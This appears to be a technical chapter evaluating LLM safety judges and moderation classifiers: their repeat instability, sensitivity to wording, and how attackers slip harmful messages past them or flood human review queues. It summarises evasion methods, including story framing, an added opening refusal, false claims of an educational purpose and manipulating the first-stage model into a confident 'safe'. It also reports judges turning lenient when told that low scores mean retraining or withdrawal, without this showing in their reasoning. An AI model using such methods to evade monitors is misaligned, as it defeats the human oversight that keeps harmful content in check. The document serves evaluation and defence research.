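Both classifiers catch the same 80 harmful messages, but the first needs almost three times as many reviewers. Its reviewers would see about 33 harmless messages for every harmful one, and people who rarely find anything harmful may start to skim. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the queue would hold only 179 messages, and almost half would be harmful.

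An operator could not detect an attack from the queue's length either. If senders reworded their messages and got 20 of the 80 through, the longer queue would shrink only from 2,753 to 2,733. The operator would need to send test messages with known answers through the system to detect one.

Blocking flagged messages automatically would save the reviewers' time, but the harmless senders would then bear the cost.

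### Using a second model to shorten the queue

Instead of sending every flagged message to a person, a service can ask a slower model first. Li and colleagues suggest an LLM check on Jev's uncertain, low-severity verdicts, though they did not test it. If the service in the example sent all of its flagged messages to GPT-6 Astra, 27.5% of messages would need the second call. With typical response times of 0.7 and 4.6 seconds, the average wait would be about

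0.7 + 0.275 × 4.6 ≈ 2.0 seconds

This arrangement works well when nobody is attacking. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Jev compared pairs of answers and passed the ones it was unsure about to GPT-6. The combination cost 57% as much as GPT-6 alone and was right 92.5% of the time, compared with 93.1% for GPT-6 alone. But Jev escalated 46.5% of the pairs. A second model can handle that many, but most teams of human reviewers would be overwhelmed.

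A message that manipulates the first model into returning a confident "safe" never reaches the second model, so the second model can't catch it. Tang and Zheng add that escalation recovers little when the two models make the same mistakes. The second model can also be easier to manipulate than the first. If GPT-6 Astra was wrong to pass so many of the requests for a general explanation, using it to clear the messages Jev flagged would let many of those requests through.

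### Filling the queue on purpose

An attacker may also want to overload the human reviewers, which *JevAdvBench* treats as a separate goal. The attacker can do this just by lowering the model's confidence in correct decisions, because the service then has to send those decisions to a person.

Li and colleagues tried a simple version by adding a reassuring remark to harmless requests. The GLM judges then flagged 19–31% of the requests, up from 9–12%. Jev and the GPT judges showed no change beyond their normal variation. Someone who sent 1,000 of these messages to a service with a GLM judge would trigger 190 to 310 reviews, even though none of the messages would break a rule.

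Birur and colleagues therefore recommend judging a confidence threshold by both the wrong decisions it lets through and the extra reviews an attack creates. The Provenance Gate has an advantage because outsiders' comments can't influence which cases it escalates. Outsiders can still fill the review queue if they can submit cases themselves.

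## How much scores change when nobody is attacking

A classifier can rate the same text differently on two occasions. If a researcher adds a sentence between the two ratings, a random change is mistaken for an effect of the sentence. The attack success rate is especially prone to this error because it includes only cases that the classifier flagged the first time. Those cases can only stay flagged or pass, so every random change counts as a successful attack.

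Suppose a judge always flags 70 of 100 harmful messages, never flags 10, and flags each of the other 20 half the time. On the first run it flags about 80. A researcher then sends the same 100 messages again. The judge flags about 80 again, but 5 of the original 80 now pass and 5 that passed before are now flagged. An "attack" that changed nothing would have a success rate of 5 out of 80, or about 6%.

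### Asking the same question again

In their October comparison, Li and colleagues measured this instability by sending each system 200 moderation requests and 200 emails twice more, unchanged, and counting how often the resulting action differed.

| System | Moderation | Phishing |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 1.0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.5% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 5.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 5.8% | 3.3% |
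| GLM-5.2 | 4.8% | 3.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8.6% | 1.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Not tested | 0% |

Jev's actions were much more stable than its scores. Its severity score changed on 75% of the repeated moderation requests, but the changes were small and rarely crossed the threshold. More actions would change in a deployment with more cases close to a threshold.

These rates affect how to read the results of the weaker attacks. Claiming to be a researcher got 6% of flagged requests, or about 5 out of 79, past GPT-6 Astra. That is less than its 7.5% repeat rate, so the claim may have done nothing. But the repeat rate also covers harmless requests, changes to a stricter action, and moves between block and review, none of which would count as a successful attack. The right figure for comparison is therefore probably lower than 7.5%, and the claim could have had a small effect. Li and colleagues call the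 effect real because its confidence interval excludes zero, but an unstable judge would let some flagged requests through even if the attack were useless.

The same 6% success rate for the sentence denying harm and lawbreaking is more informative for Jev, because fewer than one of its 79 flagged requests should have changed by chance at its repeat rate. Instability can't plausibly explain why 56% of GPT-6 Astra's flags disappeared when a message asked only for a general explanation.

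An average repeat rate can also hide large differences between tasks. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two LLM judges choose repeatedly between the same pairs of answers on 29 tasks. On many tasks a judge made the same choice every time, but on a few its choices split almost evenly between the two answers. The average rate from one test set is therefore a poor guide to another that contains many such unstable cases.

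### Rewriting the policy without changing its meaning

A developer can subtract the repeat rate from the effect of any other change:

excess changes = share changed after the edit − share changed on a plain repeat

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) used this measure to test LLM judges that rate the logs of AI agents against a written safety policy. Another model rewrote the policy by rearranging its sentences, swapping in synonyms, or moving the exceptions to the front. The researchers used a rewrite only if three people agreed that it preserved the meaning.

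| Judge | Changed on a plain repeat | Excess changes after a rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% |

Most of GPT-5.4-mini's changes would have happened even if the wording had stayed the same. Without the subtraction, it would have looked like one of the judges most sensitive to wording. All the judges ran at a temperature of zero, which is supposed to remove randomness from a model's choice of words, but verdicts still changed, so that setting doesn't guarantee a stable verdict.

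Moving the exceptions had the largest effect on DeepSeek, with 9.1% excess changes. The judges' verdicts depended partly on where in the policy an exception appeared, which counts against the view that explicit criteria solve the problem. The verdicts also depended on the policy's content. When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, 32% to 71% of verdicts changed, almost all from unsafe to safe.

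### The style of a text

Style can affect a rating even when the writer isn't trying to influence it. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested this on four open models that rate chatbot replies: a classifier built for the HarmBench test set, Google's ShieldGemma, WildGuard and Llama Guard 3. They took 100 replies that people had labelled, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one as bullet points, as a news report and as a story. New human labels for the rewritten replies matched the old ones almost perfectly, so the rewriting had barely changed which replies were harmful.

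Bullet points changed little. Storytelling had the largest effect:

| Model | Harmful replies missed, original | Missed, as a story | Harmless replies flagged, original | Flagged, as a story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

Because each story has a plain version for comparison, this is better evidence that stories hide harm than GLiGuard's errors, which were not counted. But the sample is small. The HarmBench classifier's 24-point increase is 12 replies out of 50, and WildGuard's 10-point increase is 5.

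The last two columns show that the three models that missed more harm also raised fewer false alarms, as they would with higher thresholds. That can't be the whole explanation, because the HarmBench classifier's accuracy also fell, from 83% to 75%. But a service that mostly receives stories could catch some of the missed harm by lowering the threshold.

The researchers had to trust that their rewriting model preserved the harm. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Style Over Substance* by adding a short passage before or after each reply without changing the reply itself. They tested eight judges on 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals, using nine kinds of passage. They also measured how often each judge gave different judgments of the same reply when no passage was added.

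The verdicts of most judges rarely changed. Disclaimers, moral reflections and other passages that only changed the tone reversed about 2% of the correct verdicts of GPT-4o-mini and Llama Guard 4, and at most 0.6% for the other language models. Passages that made a new claim had more effect. A brief refusal placed before the unchanged harmful answer reversed 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct "unsafe" verdicts, compared with a repeat rate of 0.5%. A false statement that the material was for a university course reversed 12.3% of Llama Guard 4's correct "unsafe" verdicts.

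None of the effects on DeepSeek's model exceeded 3.5%, but its judgements varied on 4.8% of replies even when the replies were unchanged, so Zhou and colleagues draw no conclusion about it. Some passages made judges stricter. With a moralising ending, Llama Guard 4 flagged 16 harmful replies that it had previously missed, and it still flagged all the harmful replies it had flagged before.

Two of their results support the view that unclear questions cause these changes. When GPT-4o-mini received a shorter prompt telling it to ignore tone and framing and grade only usable harmful content, the opening refusal reversed 1.7% of its verdicts instead of 19.9%. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's policy-reading models, never changed more than 1.2% of its verdicts, which is less than its own repeat rate. It did this well as a classifier even though it had done poorly at resisting users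 when OpenAI tested it as a chatbot.

Ordinary rewording, with no change of genre and no added passage, affects some models much more than others. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) tested classifiers that screen instructions to AI agents, using typos, paraphrases and several writing styles. These changed the verdicts of general-purpose models at most 1.4 percentage points more often than a placebo did. Translation had a larger effect on every model whose verdicts changed at all. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) tested six older guard models and found them much more sensitive. Paraphrasing reversed fewer than 1% of their confident "safe" verdicts but 36% to 75% of their confident "unsafe" verdicts. With some guard models, a sender may therefore get a harmful message through just by happening to phrase it differently.

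### Telling a judge what depends on its verdict

An operator can also shift the scores by accident. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges become more lenient when they know what a bad score will lead to. Three judges rated the same 1,520 chatbot replies under four conditions, for a total of 18,240 judgments. The replies included acceptable, borderline and overtly harmful ones, as well as refusals. In one condition, the instructions mentioned no consequences. In the other three, the judge learned either that low scores would lead to the model's retraining, that low scores would lead to its permanent withdrawal, or that high scores would lead to its release to millions of people.

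The effect on borderline replies was largest in a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. It rated 33.1% of them unsafe when no consequences were stated, and 23.3% when told that high scores would lead to wide release. Gupta and colleagues had expected the prospect of wide release to make judges stricter.

They conclude that judges become consistently more lenient, because "unsafe" verdicts did not increase in 58 of 72 comparisons. That count includes comparisons with no change. In their detailed results, the share of "unsafe" verdicts fell in 46 comparisons, stayed the same in 10 and rose in 16, which makes 56 without an increase, two fewer than they report. Half of the 72 comparisons concern acceptable replies and refusals, where fewer "unsafe" verdicts usually means fewer false alarms.

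The comparisons aren't independent either, because all three consequences used the same replies and the same set of baseline verdicts. A baseline that happened to be strict would make all three look lenient. The researchers didn't repeat the baseline, and DeepSeek-R1 ran at a temperature of 0.6, where some random variation is normal.

Even so, the effect is probably real on some material. On borderline replies from HarmBench, the share of "unsafe" verdicts fell in all nine comparisons, by an average of 5.9 points. On borderline replies from WildGuard's dataset the average fall was only 1.3 points, and the condition that produced the largest drop on HarmBench raised DeepSeek-R1's share by 2.4 points. On overtly harmful replies the average fall was about 1.5 points. The judges date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

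The study's most worrying finding is that the stated consequences never appeared in DeepSeek-R1's visible reasoning. If so, a developer can't tell from the reasoning that the consequences influenced the verdict. But Gupta and colleagues relied on a keyword search, which would miss indirect references. The keywords also included "consequence" and "production", and it would be odd for neither word to appear in 4,560 judgments that include discussions of harmful chemistry, so a count of zero makes it fairly likely that something was wrong with the search.

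### Headlines that raise or lower severity

The studies of style and consequences mostly used yes-or-no verdicts. In *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) found that ordinary news wording raised some severity scores and lowered others. They wrote several Chinese headlines for each of 60 events, half of them real, and asked four Chinese models to rate each event's severity from one to five.

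Emotional wording raised the severity rating by 0.65 to 0.88 points compared with a neutral headline, and a positive version lowered it by 0.34 to 0.52. Shifts of this size can change the resulting action when the rating is near a threshold, as in the padlock example.

Giving the models the article as well as the headline removed 54% to 80% of the upward shift. If the percentages apply to the increases from emotional wording, the remaining bias would be between about 0.16 and 0.35 points. The reduction is a good reason to give a classifier the underlying facts whenever they are available. But it doesn't show how well the article would counter wording that makes an event sound milder, which an attacker would use.

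The emotional headlines also replaced an exact number with an approximate one, so they differed in content as well as wording. Zhou and Zhang report no confidence intervals that account for the same event being rated many times. They also asked 20 people to rate how misleading some of the headlines were. A negative verb raised the people's ratings by 0.76 points and the models' by 0.33 to 1.06, so the models may be reproducing a human tendency.

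Such headlines are common. Zhou and Zhang examined 63,926 headlines from three Chinese outlets and classed 7% to 17% of each outlet's headlines as strongly framed. A model that rates news by headline alone will therefore get some severity scores wrong even when nobody is trying to manipulate it.

### Judges that flag too much or too little

A rating can also be stable but wrong, and the error doesn't always favour the attacker. Much of the evidence comes from jailbreak research, where a judge decides from a chatbot's reply whether the jailbreak worked. A judge that flags too many replies makes the chatbot look less safe than it is.

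*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that this happens often. The researchers attacked four chatbots with five methods, collected 6,642 human labels for the replies, and compared those labels with the verdicts of four judges, including Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier. In a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges were right only slightly more than half the time. Moving the threshold did not help much, because harmful and harmless replies received similar scores.

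The judge's errors changed which attack looked most effective in one comparison. One method sends a chatbot thousands of slightly altered versions of a request and succeeds if the judge flags any of the replies. With so many replies, the judge is likely to wrongly flag a harmless one. This method ranked first, but it ranked last once the researchers allowed for the judge's false alarms.

Using several judges didn't solve the problem. On some requests, the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were still usually wrong. Any defence that averages several models, as SRD-Guard does, could fail in the same way, because averaging can't remove errors that the models share.

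The near-chance accuracy doesn't apply to ordinary traffic, however. People labelled only replies that another judge had flagged as harmful, so the sample left out plain refusals, which judges easily get right, and any harmful replies that the other judge had missed. The study is strong evidence that judges raise false alarms on difficult replies, but it can't show how often they miss harmful replies.

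*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) measured both missed harmful replies and false flags on 596 replies, each labelled by three people. The HarmBench classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful replies, but 16.5% of its flags were wrong. Three small general-purpose models used as judges caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful replies, and most of their flags were right.

People judged about 45% of the replies harmful. The error rates that Gao reports are enough to work out what each judge would have concluded from the same replies.

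| Judge | Harmful replies caught | Flags that were correct | Share of all replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 84% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 81% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 94% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 89% | 3% |

A chatbot could appear to produce harmful replies 53% of the time or 3% of the time, depending only on the judge. Gao suggests multiplying the reported share by the share of flags that are correct. For the HarmBench classifier this gives 44%, close to the human figure. For Qwen2.5-3B it turns 3% into less than 3%, because the correction removes false alarms and ignores missed harm. The full correction is

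true share = share flagged × share of flags that are correct ÷ share of harmful replies caught

For Qwen2.5-3B the last number is 0.059 and rests on only 16 replies, so a small error in it would change the answer enormously.

These LLM judges are small, and Gao did not try to improve their prompt, so better judges would probably miss less. For example, the GLM judges caught most of the harmful requests in the October comparison, but those requests were blatant, and the judges may not do as well on chatbot replies.

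### What a sound test needs

A sound test of manipulation starts with human labels, and they have to cover cases the classifier passed as well as cases it flagged. Otherwise the researcher can count false alarms or missed harm, but not both. People should label the original and the altered text without knowing the classifier's verdict. This catches errors in the benchmark's own labels, as it did for Zhou and colleagues. Two annotators checked 100 verdicts that had changed after an added passage, and they attributed 90 to the judge. In the other 10, the benchmark had labelled a reply as a refusal although it contained harmful content. (About half of the 100 came from a simple keyword filter that the researchers had included for comparison.)

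Each text needs more than one annotator. Gao had two people check 80 harmful replies that a judge had misclassified, and they disagreed on five. All five were harmful, and in two of them the opening refusal that had misled the judge also misled an annotator.

The researcher should also repeat every rating, including those of the altered text, because an alteration can make a judge less stable as well as more lenient. GPT-4o-mini's repeated ratings differed for 0.5% of the original replies, but for 10% of those with a refusal added at the front. Most of the reversed verdicts were consistent across repeats, so taking the majority of three ratings is not much of a defence. It lowered the share of verdicts reversed only from 19.9% to 18.2%.

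When repeat scores are available, the fairest comparison is case by case. Suppose a judge flags 79 harmful requests, and the researcher sends each one again twice, once unchanged and once with an added sentence. Only the requests that get different results in the two versions help measure the sentence's effect. If 5 requests pass only with the sentence and 1 passes only without it, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in five even if the sentence had no effect. A split of 40 to 1 would be overwhelming evidence that the sentence works.

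Classifiers need to be compared at the same false-alarm rate. Part of Jev's advantage in the October comparison may come from flagging more readily, which lets a score fall further before a harmful message passes. A researcher could raise Jev's thresholds until it flagged only 15% of the harmless moderation requests, as GPT-6 Astra did, and then run the attacks again. Some of the harmful requests would be much closer to passing, so the results could change considerably.

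Finally, a judge that does well on one test may do badly on another. The HarmBench classifier agreed with people on 90% of the replies in Gao's test, on 83% in the test by Eiras and colleagues, and on as few as 45% of one chatbot's replies in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. Llama Guard 3 never changed its answer when given the same email again and was hardly affected by storytelling, yet a single sentence made it miss most of the phishing it had caught. Among the four smaller judges that Weng and colleagues tested, GPT-5.4-mini was the least affected by rewording under one safety policy and the most affected under a second. They suggest publishing a "Judge Card" with each judge's stability figures, and developers should want one for the policy their judge will apply.
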